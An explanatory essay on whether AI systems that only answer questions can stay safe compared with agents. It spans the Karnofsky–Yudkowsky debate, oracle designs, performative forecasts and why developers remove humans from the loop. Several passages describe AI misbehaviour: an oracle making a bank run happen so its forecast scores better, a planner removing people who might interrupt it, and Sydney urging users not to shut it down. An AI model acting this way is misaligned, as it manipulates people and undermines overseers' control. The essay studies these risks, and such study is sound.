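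The difference can depend on what the prediction function predicts. A comment under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* notes that the function could predict either what would happen if people carried out an action or what would happen if the program *recommended* it. If the advice is to sell a particular share, the first kind of program estimates the proceeds of the sale. The second kind estimates everything that follows once the reader has seen the advice, including a panic in which the reader sells all their other shares too. Yudkowsky's disease example needs the second kind, because only that kind chooses its advice for its effects on the reader.

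Yudkowsky conceded that a superhuman planner with readable thoughts was "not unthinkable", but he expected it to be hard to build, and another commenter gave a good reason why. Google Maps can present its answers with a fixed routine because its designers knew that a line on a map is a helpful way to show a route. Nobody knows in advance what a general adviser will be asked, so the program itself has to work out how to present its answers.

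Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how software normally works. Karnofsky thought that a tool should be the "default picture" of AGI because most programs can run as tools. According to Yudkowsky, people get this impression because they notice the programs they interact with. A computer reallocates memory without its owner's approval, and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's. High-frequency trading programs buy and sell within microseconds, too fast for a person to approve each trade. Yudkowsky was surely right that most code runs this way, but it is less clear that the same holds for software that makes consequential plans, since reallocating memory rarely needs human review.

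### The objection that he attacked only some tools

One commenter thought that Yudkowsky had not really answered Karnofsky, because Karnofsky had pointed to a vast space of possible designs and Yudkowsky had shown at most that a small part of it was dangerous. Another commenter asked how anyone could know that the dangerous part was small, since every tool powerful enough to be interesting might secretly be an agent. The first replied that this was what Yudkowsky needed to prove, and that he would have to start by showing that Google Maps was secretly an agent.

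The objection is fair, because a few examples of badly designed tools can't show that all tools are dangerous. But Google Maps can't settle the matter either, because it only plans routes and Karnofsky's claim was about AGI. Tallinn had already raised this with him. He suspected that the "Google Maps AGI" was either a narrow program, safe because it was worse than people at something crucial such as programming, or really an oracle. Karnofsky mostly rejected the first option. He wanted a fully general system that was as harmless to its user as a map, and nobody could point to one in 2012.

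### Bostrom's oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom classified AI systems as oracles, genies, sovereigns or tools. An oracle might explain how to eliminate malaria when asked, and a genie might eliminate it on request. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to operate in the world, so one with a mandate to improve human health might start on malaria without anyone mentioning it. A tool is software that nobody has designed to pursue goals.

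The first three types are easier to distinguish in theory than in practice. A genie that shows its plan and waits for approval is close to an oracle. If an obedient user keeps asking an oracle "what should I do next?", the oracle is close to a sovereign, although the user carries out its advice.

Bostrom's doubts about tools concern how programmers would make them powerful. In ordinary software, the programmer knows how to do the task and writes the method. If nobody knows the method, the programmer can instead write a test for success and have the program search for something that passes. Bostrom warned that the search may find a solution that passes the test in a way nobody intended, or that the search process may begin to behave like an agent.

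He illustrated the first danger with a real experiment. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best ones, to produce a circuit that generates a regular oscillating signal. One successful circuit looked as though it shouldn't work. It turned out to be acting as a radio, picking up and amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. It passed the researchers' test because the test rewarded oscillation from any source.

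The second danger arises if the search program is sophisticated enough to plan its own work. It might choose which possibilities to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its computing time. While looking for a plan likely to succeed, it could find one that begins with acquiring more computers and getting rid of the people who might interrupt it. Nobody would have given the program this goal, but the plan would score well because more computing power and fewer interruptions help with almost any search.

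The radio circuit is good evidence for the first danger but hardly any for the second, because an evolutionary algorithm makes no plans about its own operation and the circuit affected nothing beyond its own output. For the second danger to occur, the program would have to both devise a plan for the search and have some way to carry it out. Karnofsky's tool runs on fixed data and has no instructions for acting, so it would need a security flaw or a careless operator to carry out such a plan. Its designers could still miss a dangerous plan in the answer itself, so Yudkowsky's problem of checking remains.

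According to a commenter in the 2012 discussion, Bostrom also suggested that an agent might sometimes be safer than a tool. If something went wrong unexpectedly, an agent with good goals would try to fix it, whereas nobody could predict what a tool without goals would do. Another commenter added that people with extremely powerful tools are not very safe either. Both points assume that someone can give an agent good goals, which Karnofsky considered hopeless.

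### Drexler's bounded services

In the 2012 discussion, one reader suggested that a general tool could consist of many narrow ones. Most would each answer one kind of question well, one would decide which of them to use, and another would select the answers to show the user. But the reader said that somebody would have to write all these tools, and that an AI that could write them itself would need general intelligence.

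Eric Drexler, whose plan for confining superhuman systems Vinge had dismissed in 1993, gave a detailed answer in his report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people could get every capability of a general agent from a collection of AI services, each performing a bounded task with limited resources in a limited time. Developing new services is also a set of tasks, such as choosing training data, proposing designs and testing the results, so other services could do that too.

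Suppose a hospital wants a new antibiotic. One service reads the research, another proposes molecules, a third predicts which of them are toxic, and a fourth drafts a plan for a clinical trial. People choose between the proposals at each stage. The services might be far better than any human chemist, but none of them needs to have its own goal of finding a cure, remember the previous project or have preferences about future ones.

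If Drexler is right, AI can improve very quickly without any single system rewriting itself. Karnofsky had already sketched a small version of this idea, in which a tool goes through a set number of rounds of self-improvement and produces a better tool. Drexler extended it to the whole of AI research and development.

Some of Drexler's services do more than advise. A service that drives a passenger to the airport has crossed the execution threshold, but its job ends at the airport. Drexler limits the scope and duration of the task, so he is answering a slightly different question from Karnofsky. In his view, a system can safely do a great deal as long as each task has an end.

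Bounded services can be combined into an unbounded system. A company might connect a service that forecasts markets, one that plans investments and one that places orders, then leave them running. The combination could pursue profit year after year even though each service finishes its task in a second. This is Tallinn's master program again, with a company running the loop. Drexler can reply that people decide how to connect the services and can limit those connections. That is true, but safety then depends on what people choose to build. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that people will have strong reasons to take the human out of the loop.

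Drexler restated his position in January 2026. By then, what AI companies had done only partly matched it. They had trained large general models instead of assembling general ability out of many specialised services, and they sold access to the same model for translation, programming, legal research and thousands of other uses. Yet most of these uses are still bounded tasks with a budget and an end, much as he expected, and the companies use the models to help develop newer ones.

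### Bengio's Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a Scientist AI that would explain and predict. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, which still searches for the action that best achieves someone's aim, it would not rank actions by anyone's aims.

It would have two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Instead of relying on the single best theory, it averages over all of them, giving more weight to those that fit the data better:

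P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

An invented example shows why the averaging matters. Suppose someone asks whether a new industrial process will cause an explosion. One theory is 90% likely to be correct and implies a 0.1% risk. A rival theory is 10% likely to be correct and implies a 30% risk. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3.1%. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 0.1%, a risk about thirty times smaller.

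Companies first train chatbots to imitate what people write, and people write in pursuit of all kinds of goals. Scientist AI would instead treat each sentence in its data as an observation to explain. If a forum post claims that the Earth is flat, the system should conclude that someone wrote this, perhaps because they believed it, and should not become more likely to repeat the claim.

Under the proposal, Scientist AI could assist human researchers, help them find out whether safe superintelligent agents are possible, and serve as a guardrail for existing agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. Because its outputs would then take effect without human involvement, the system would cross the execution threshold, though it could only stop actions, not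 start them.

Tallinn's objection also applies to Scientist AI. The design removes goals from the predictor, but a user could still add one by asking how likely each of a thousand actions is to make them rich and having a short program carry out the most likely one. The predictor itself might also end up with goals, because a system that has learned to predict people extremely well must represent their goals in some form. Its designers would have to show that it never adopts them.

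The 2025 paper is a research plan with no finished system to test. In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. As of October 2026, the most capable general systems still come from companies that train models on human text and then reward them for successful outputs, the method the paper warns against. It is therefore still unclear whether a predictor without goals can match them. The question matters commercially because a much weaker Scientist AI would make a poor guardrail for a strong agent.

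### How the 2012 predictions turned out

In April 2023, less than a month after the release of the language model GPT-4, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to judge the old dispute. One commenter replied that "both were fairly wrong". In the commenter's view, AI had become much more general than Karnofsky's side would have predicted, but it was also "extremely non-agentic". This surprised the commenter, who had expected so much general ability to require agency.

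Other readers of West's post disagreed. One pointed out that Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, had tried to persuade users not to let anyone shut it down. Another thought that AI development was heading by default towards the kind of agents that MIRI had worried about. This commenter said the prediction would have been very wrong if, in five years, the most general systems were still "basically autocomplete", unable to take long series of actions without people, and nobody had coordinated to hold them back. The five years end in 2028, but agents can already take long series of actions, working for hours on their own.

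At first sight, the order of events supports Karnofsky, because the first widely used general systems answered questions and left people to act on the answers. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of West's post credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing this, but added that developers were already turning the systems into agents as fast as they could.

Karnofsky's argument for safety depended on a separation between finding the best action and displaying it, but language models have no such separation. A model produces both its answer and its explanation one piece of text at a time. Companies have trained it partly on people's ratings of its replies, so its training has shaped the presentation to please readers, which is close to what Yudkowsky feared. Karnofsky had also promised "transparent views" into a tool's reasoning, but nobody can get these by reading a model's billions of parameters.

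Yudkowsky's expectations were more accurate on that point than on whether a system would understand what its user wants. He had listed such understanding among the components that nobody knew how to build. A commenter on LessWrong recalled an example by MIRI's Nate Soares, based on the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the room to make sure the cauldron is full. GPT-4 mostly didn't behave like this. It interpreted requests with a fair amount of common sense, apparently because it had learned from so much human writing. The commenter added that this did not remove the concerns about deception or the pursuit of power.

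Neither man clearly predicted a system that would acquire general knowledge by imitating text, with no list of possible actions and no built-in goal to maximise in the world. Dario Amodei, who took part in the 2011 phone call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, came closest to giving a warning. He told Karnofsky and Tallinn that ideas such as "friendly AI" were so vague that they might not apply at all to what happened.

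A language model can still work as an adviser if its developer gives it no access to other software. But then the surrounding software keeps advice separate from action, whereas Karnofsky had hoped that the program that produces the advice would do so itself. A commenter on West's post noted that if a laboratory doesn't connect its model to software that lets it act, people on the internet will quickly do it themselves.

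## Is giving an answer already a way of acting?

A system without access to other software can still affect the people who read its answers. Even Google Maps is often blamed for making traffic worse, especially in Los Angeles. If every driver takes the route that looks quickest for one car, the roads can become slower for everyone. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that no hard boundary separates an algorithm from its environment, and calls drivers "appendages" of the tool. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes a similar point about an oracle in a perfect box. Even with every other route blocked, "the AI can affect the world through its answers".

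Taken literally, this would remove the execution threshold, because any answer that somebody reads would count as an action. Answers do have effects, but whether that makes an adviser the same kind of thing as an agent depends on how those effects come about.

Some answers are actions in themselves. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin argued that people use words to do things as well as to describe them. A company chair who says "You are now Treasurer" makes an appointment by saying so, which philosophers call a speech act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* explains that speech acts work only under the right conditions, so a passer-by can't name a ship, and a bet needs someone to accept it. Persuading is not a speech act in this sense, because nobody can persuade a listener just by saying "I persuade you".

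A chatbot that writes "your loan is approved" usually has no more power to approve the loan than a passer-by who says the same words. But if a bank's rules make the software's verdict final, those words do approve the loan, and the software has crossed the execution threshold even though it produced only text. Most answers, however, take effect only if their readers respond.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

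Sometimes an answer becomes true because people act on it. Suppose a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The higher payments then make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict. Forecasts of traffic and share prices can also be performative. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the research, finds performative predictions wherever a prediction concerns people.

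A forecast can also make itself false. If a warning about an epidemic leads a government to close schools, the disease may spread less than predicted. The forecast then looks wrong because people acted on it, as *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out.

A performative forecast is accurate only if it is still correct after people have reacted to it. If f(q) is the true probability of an event once someone has announced the forecast q, an accurate forecast is a fixed point, meaning a q for which f(q) = q. There may be one, several or none. For example, suppose regulators rescue every bank whose announced risk of failure reaches 50% and ignore the rest. A bank that will probably fail without help then has no accurate forecast, because a forecast of 50% or more triggers a rescue that makes failure unlikely, and any forecast below 50% is too low.

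A hypothetical example with two fixed points shows why this matters for oracles. An oracle announces the probability q that a bank will fail. If q is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the true chance of failure is 0.10. If q is 0.5 or more, they panic and withdraw their money, and the true chance is 0.98. The oracle would therefore be accurate whether it announced 0.10 or 0.98.

Suppose the developers score the oracle by log loss, a standard penalty for forecasts. If p is the true probability, the expected penalty is:

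expected log loss = −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

| Forecast announced (q) | True chance afterwards (p) | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.441 |
| 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.519 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.098 |

A lower penalty is better, so an oracle rewarded only for accuracy does best by announcing 0.98, which causes the failure. Penalising squared error instead gives the same ranking. Both penalties are smaller when the outcome is more certain, and a bank in a panic is more predictable than a calm one. Neither penalty accounts for harm. If the panic raised the risk only to 0.85, the penalty for announcing 0.85 would be about 0.423, and the harmless forecast would score better.

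The oracle in this example has no access to anyone's money and tells no lies. Yudkowsky worried about programs that steer people through their choice of words, but this oracle can do so with a single number. Its record wouldn't reveal its influence either, because about 98 out of 100 such banks would fail, as it predicted. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes more generally how predictors can shape the data and still make forecasts computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

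However, the incentive arises only if the oracle's training or reasoning accounts for the effect of announcing its prediction. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that language models first learn by a form of log loss. But they learn from text that already exists, and a prediction about an old newspaper article can't change the article. The danger would come from publishing a system's forecasts, waiting to see what happens and rewarding the system for being right.

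### Can developers reward honest forecasts?

The usual way to get honest forecasts is to use a proper scoring rule, such as log loss, under which forecasters expect their best score if they report what they believe. But most of the theory assumes that forecasts don't affect events. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes McCarthy stating this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper.

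Without that assumption, a proper scoring rule can reward inaccurate forecasts as well as harmful ones. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI predicts a run on a bank. The chance of a run rises smoothly with the forecast and equals it at three fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%. If the AI announces 90%, its forecast is accurate and its expected log loss is about 0.325. If it announces 95%, the true chance rises only to about 92.8%, so the forecast is too high, yet the expected loss falls to about 0.264. The exaggerated forecast makes the run more certain, which lowers the expected loss by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

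They prove that the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, under fairly mild mathematical assumptions and leaving aside forecasts that completely rule out some outcome. In their simulations, which use very simple models, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

For questions with two possible outcomes, they found scoring rules that bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point, provided there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts influence events. However, these rules make the stakes very uneven. For a human forecaster, accuracy might be worth millions of dollars near 67% but only a few cents near 50%. Such a rule also still favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so an oracle could forecast honestly and still have a reason to start the panic. For three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily accurate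 forecasts. This limit is serious because adding the outcome "the government rescues the bank" gives the bank question three outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation, but its model covers only two outcomes.

Another approach is to stop rewarding the system for its influence. Developers can find the forecast that best fits the situation the last one produced, publish it and repeat, much as companies retrain models on new data. This procedure never compares one fixed point with another. In the invented bank example, an oracle that starts at 0.3 settles at 0.10, while one that starts at 0.6 causes a panic and settles at 0.98.

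Oesterheld and colleagues think such a system would probably be safer, because it wouldn't choose between fixed points to serve a goal. That seems right, but depositors would still panic if the system happened to start at 0.6. Perdomo and colleagues guarantee that retraining will settle down only if, among other conditions, small changes in the model have small effects on the world. A sudden panic at 0.5 breaks this condition. Even a forecast that has settled down may be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives the example of a student who is told they will probably do badly in an exam, gives up studying and gets a lower grade.

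### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose rewarding an oracle only when nobody reads its answer. In their "counterfactual oracle", a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and gives the reward. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with no reward before people see what it wrote. It gains nothing by influencing readers, because nobody reads the answers it is rewarded for. In the bank example, it would report how likely the bank is to fail if nobody hears a forecast, presumably 0.10.

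The drawback is that its answers describe a world in which nobody has read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Announcing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. An accurate public forecast would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were hidden, but not when they were public.

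This drawback can be an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because people act on them. To prevent a disaster, they need to know what will happen if they do nothing.

The design also works only for questions whose hidden answers an automatic system can check. Asking whether a new treatment works, for example, is useful only if doctors still test the treatment when they haven't seen the answer. And when an answer is hidden, people must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle might then base its answer on a world in which they had read the second one's.

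Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that people consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". A one-word answer is very unlikely to persuade anyone to release the oracle, but it could easily start a bank run. In the invented example, an oracle rewarded for correct answers would be right 98% of the time if it said the bank would fail and 90% if it said the bank would survive. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the worst questions to ask are those whose answers can make an unlikely outcome likely. They also warn against splitting a long answer between several oracles, because messages that are safe separately could be dangerous together.

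Restricting an oracle's subject matter avoids self-fulfilling answers more completely. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) discusses oracles that only do mathematics, where an oracle's answer can't change whether a theorem is true. But the answers to many of the questions people would most like to ask an oracle, about markets, wars and epidemics, depend on how people behave.

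### How well can an AI persuade people?

The depositors in the bank example react to a number, but a system that holds a conversation can also argue with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who are unusually good at persuasion, in four experiments that included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

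In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The chats typically lasted about 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

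| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The human experts had a fair chance. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, and a typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations.

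In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage probably comes from the amount of information it delivers. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The researchers let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by about four points. Its lead over these coached debaters disappeared when it was limited to messages of about 55 words at human speed. Restricting an oracle's output may make it less persuasive, though the restricted AI still did as well as some of the best debaters in the world.

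False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Readers in that position can reject an answer, but they have no good way of knowing when they should.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked to strangers by text, so the results may not apply to face-to-face conversations or conversations between friends. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, so the results don't show that it tries to influence people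 on its own.

### What difference does a person make?

Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, but the other 52% did not. This illustrates the best reply to the claim that every output is an action, which is that advice needs someone to carry it out, and that person may refuse.

Relying on a person to act also slows things down. Depositors have to read an alarming forecast, believe it and move their money, and meanwhile the oracle's owner can correct the forecast or the central bank can offer a loan. A program that withdraws money whenever a forecast reaches 50% leaves no time for either. People also limit the scale, since an investor who can follow a program's advice on 20 trades a day can't follow it on 20,000. Finally, someone is responsible for the decision. *When the Machine Starts to Act* describes the "human interval between knowing and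 doing" as the place where people hesitate and responsibility lies. A doctor who prescribes a drug on a program's advice still has to be able to justify the prescription.

These differences are large enough to justify distinguishing outputs from actions. The oracle's forecast is an output, and the withdrawals are the depositors' actions. The forecast can still cause a bank to fail, but people have a chance to prevent the damage, which they may not have if the software moves the money itself.

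How much the freedom to refuse helps depends on the situation. In a bank run, it helps very little. A depositor who knows that the forecast is self-fulfilling still does best to withdraw, because anyone who waits may lose their savings. Thousands of depositors can each make a sensible decision and together cause the bank failure that gives the oracle its best score. It would also be hard to hold any one of them responsible.

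The reply is even weaker when people approve things without reading them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, and may lose the skills to check them. According to the essay, there are signs that work pressure is leading the people who oversee American military drones to approve what they are given without checking it.

Suppose a clerk has to review, in an eight-hour day, 600 payments proposed by an AI. That leaves 48 seconds for each, which may be enough to spot a misspelled name but not a forged invoice. The clerk's employer could test this by slipping in some forged invoices and counting how many the clerk rejects. If the clerk rejects none, those payments go through just as they would without a clerk. The clerk may still get the blame when something goes wrong, despite having had no real chance to prevent it.

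## Why are systems that answer questions turned into agents?

An employer whose clerk approves all 600 payments in a day, including those for forged invoices, will probably start to wonder whether the clerk is needed. The clerk draws a salary, and an invoice that arrives at five o'clock has to wait until morning. The software already produces the list of payments, so programming it to make them itself may take only an afternoon.

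### How text becomes an action

Suppose an online shop wants a language model to handle complaints. Its developers write a short program around the model, roughly like this:

```
text = instructions + list of functions + customer's message
repeat at most 20 times:
    output = model(text)
    if output contains no function request:
        show output to the customer and stop
    result = run(requested function)
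    text = text + output + result
```

A customer writes that a £40 lamp arrived broken. The program puts this message after the shop's instructions and the descriptions of two functions, `look_up_order` and `issue_refund`, and passes everything to the model as one text. The model continues the text with a structured request, such as `{"function": "look_up_order", "order": 4417}`. The model has no access to the shop's database, so the program recognises the request by its format, searches the database and adds what it finds to the end of the text: one lamp, £40, delivered on Tuesday.

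The program then runs the model again on the longer text. The model keeps no memory between runs, so it works only from this text. This time it writes a request to refund £40 on order 4417. The program sends the request to the shop's payment company, which makes the refund, and the program adds a confirmation to the text. On the third run, the model writes an apology with no function request, so the program displays it and stops. Programs like this usually also stop after a set number of rounds, when a budget runs out, or when a person interrupts.

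The model has produced only text. If it had written "I have refunded your £40" without the structured request, the customer would have received the message but no money. The line that begins `result = run` turns a request into an action, and the shop can change that line without changing the model. For example, the program could ask an employee to confirm any refund over £100, or print each request for an employee to carry out.

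Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study of coding agents, uses the definition that an agent based on a language model "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The tools and the loop are part of the surrounding program. The goal is stated in the instructions, but the model's training affects how persistently it works towards that goal when something goes wrong. The shop's program is in effect Jaan Tallinn's "master" program, and it is about as short as he expected.

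### From autocomplete to coding agents

Hobbyists were already writing loops like this in 2023, so the loop alone doesn't explain why agents became common only in 2025.

| Date | System | What happened to its output |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | GitHub Copilot | It appeared as suggested code while a developer typed |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | People read it or copied it elsewhere |
| March 2023 | Auto-GPT | A program ran searches and saved files, then fed the results back to the model |
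| June 2023 | OpenAI's function calling | Developers' own software ran requests that the model wrote in a standard format |
| October 2024 | Claude's "computer use" | It moved a cursor and clicked buttons |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | It operated a web browser for a customer |
| Early 2025 | Claude Code and other coding agents | It changed files and ran code while a developer watched |
| May 2025 | GitHub's coding agent | It became a finished proposal for a developer to review |

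Auto-GPT and its imitators asked a model to divide a goal into tasks and work through them. They attracted a lot of attention and mostly failed, often by repeating a step or losing track of the goal. Much of this failure can be explained by how errors compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 82%.

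Later agents can also recover from some of their mistakes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, describe coding agents that edit several files, run tests and use the results to refine the code. A developer can assign a task to GitHub's agent as they would to a colleague. The agent starts its own virtual computer, finds the relevant code, changes it, tests it and submits a "pull request", a proposed change for someone else to accept or reject.

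Developers previously had to write a separate function for each service they wanted a model to use. With computer use, a single function can in principle let a model use any website that a person can. According to Scientific American, Anthropic's model Claude receives screenshots of a user's desktop and responds by moving the cursor and clicking. In a demonstration video, it filled in and submitted a form for a fictional supplier.

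People in the industry proposed milestones based on what a system could do. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. A system that only wrote a business plan, however good, would fail. OpenAI's five-level scale, which became public in 2024, goes from chatbots to reasoners, agents, innovators and finally organisations. It places agents above systems that only reason, although acting depends more on access than on intelligence.

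Dario Amodei separated intelligence from the ability to act more clearly in an essay of October 2024. His "powerful AI" would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He listed two other abilities separately: it could work in every way a person can at a computer, and it could complete tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision. He and Suleyman were running AI companies when they wrote, so their milestones also describe products they hoped to sell.

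### The cost of waiting for a person

In 2016, when most AI systems still only classified or predicted things, Gwern Branwen gave the best-known explanation for the move towards agents. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will be worth more than tools because people are slow, and that agents will become more intelligent because acting helps them learn. These two arguments are independent, and different evidence supports each.

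The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process speeds up when one part of it gets faster. Suppose a trading decision takes 10 seconds of computing and 10 seconds of human checking. Removing the person would make it twice as fast. If better hardware then cuts the computing to a tenth of a second, the person's 10 seconds account for 99% of the time, and removing them would make the decision about 100 times faster. Branwen concludes that a firm might replace the person with software even if the software has worse judgement.

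People can also become a source of errors. In "advanced chess", where each player uses a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to the essay, teams increasingly lost because the human had made a mistake, sometimes just a slip of the mouse.

Another of Branwen's examples has little to do with speed. YouTube replaced a program that predicted which video a user would watch next with one that learned by trial and error to select recommendations for their effect on later viewing. The work's lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The change moved the program towards the goal threshold. It came no closer to the execution threshold, because it still only displayed videos for people to choose from.

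Software development is the best test of the economic argument so far. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code each of the company's engineers added per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself and engineers no longer had to copy and paste its suggestions. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

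The timing fits Branwen's argument, since output climbed when a small human step disappeared. But the models also improved during those months, so removing the copying can't explain all of the increase. Anthropic is also reporting on its own product, and more lines of code do not necessarily make software better or more useful.

Demirer and colleagues measured how AI tools affect both the code developers write and the software they release. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone) raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%. The number of projects rose by 50% and the number of software releases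 by only 30%. The gap was larger for agents that work alongside a developer, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases.

The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps had risen in three of them and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. Anthropic's eightfold increase may therefore represent a much smaller increase in finished software. The study can't settle this because it mostly covers public code and doesn't directly measure quality. Its estimates also come from observing people who chose to adopt the tools. The paper mentions a randomised trial in which agentic tools made experienced developers 19% less productive.

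The explanation the researchers propose is a chain with weak links. Each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing a change before accepting it. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by this factor:

gain = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how heavily the next stage depends on the previous one, and σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3 and extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%.

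This is much the same logic as Amdahl's law, with review as the slow step. It supports Branwen's premise that people limit the speed of the whole process, and it gives software companies an obvious reason to automate review next. It is less clear that they would gain much. Reviewers reject bad changes as well as delaying good ones, and faster review won't help an app that nobody wants. Nobody has yet measured the effect of removing people from the end of the process. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the agents that work alone are designed so that they cannot release software.

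### Learning by acting

Branwen also argues that a system that learns from a fixed set of data is limited to what its collectors recorded. This would be true even if people checked everything instantly. An image classifier trained on 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat may learn to always answer "dog". It needs more photographs of cats, which a system that could choose its own examples would select. The problem is worse for skills. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from. An arm that tries its best guess, sees what happens and tries again can gradually improve.

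The same reasoning applies to experiments and computation. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, then played against itself and went from professional to superhuman strength, partly by exploring positions that were absent from the human games in its data. A system that can decide how long to work on each question can answer easy ones quickly and use the time saved on hard ones.

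Branwen adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer. The proof is correct, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It doesn't show how large the advantage is or whether developers can get it at a reasonable cost.

The record since 2016 is mixed. The biggest advance in general ability came from language models that learned to predict a fixed collection of text, without choosing the data or running experiments. The current version of the essay calls reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", though the least bad way to learn how to *control* something complex. Later developments fit the argument better. From 2024, companies used reinforcement learning to train models that reason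 at length before they answer, and these models did much better at mathematics and programming. A coding agent can also do a small experiment by running a test to find out why a program crashes, which a model that can only describe the test cannot do.

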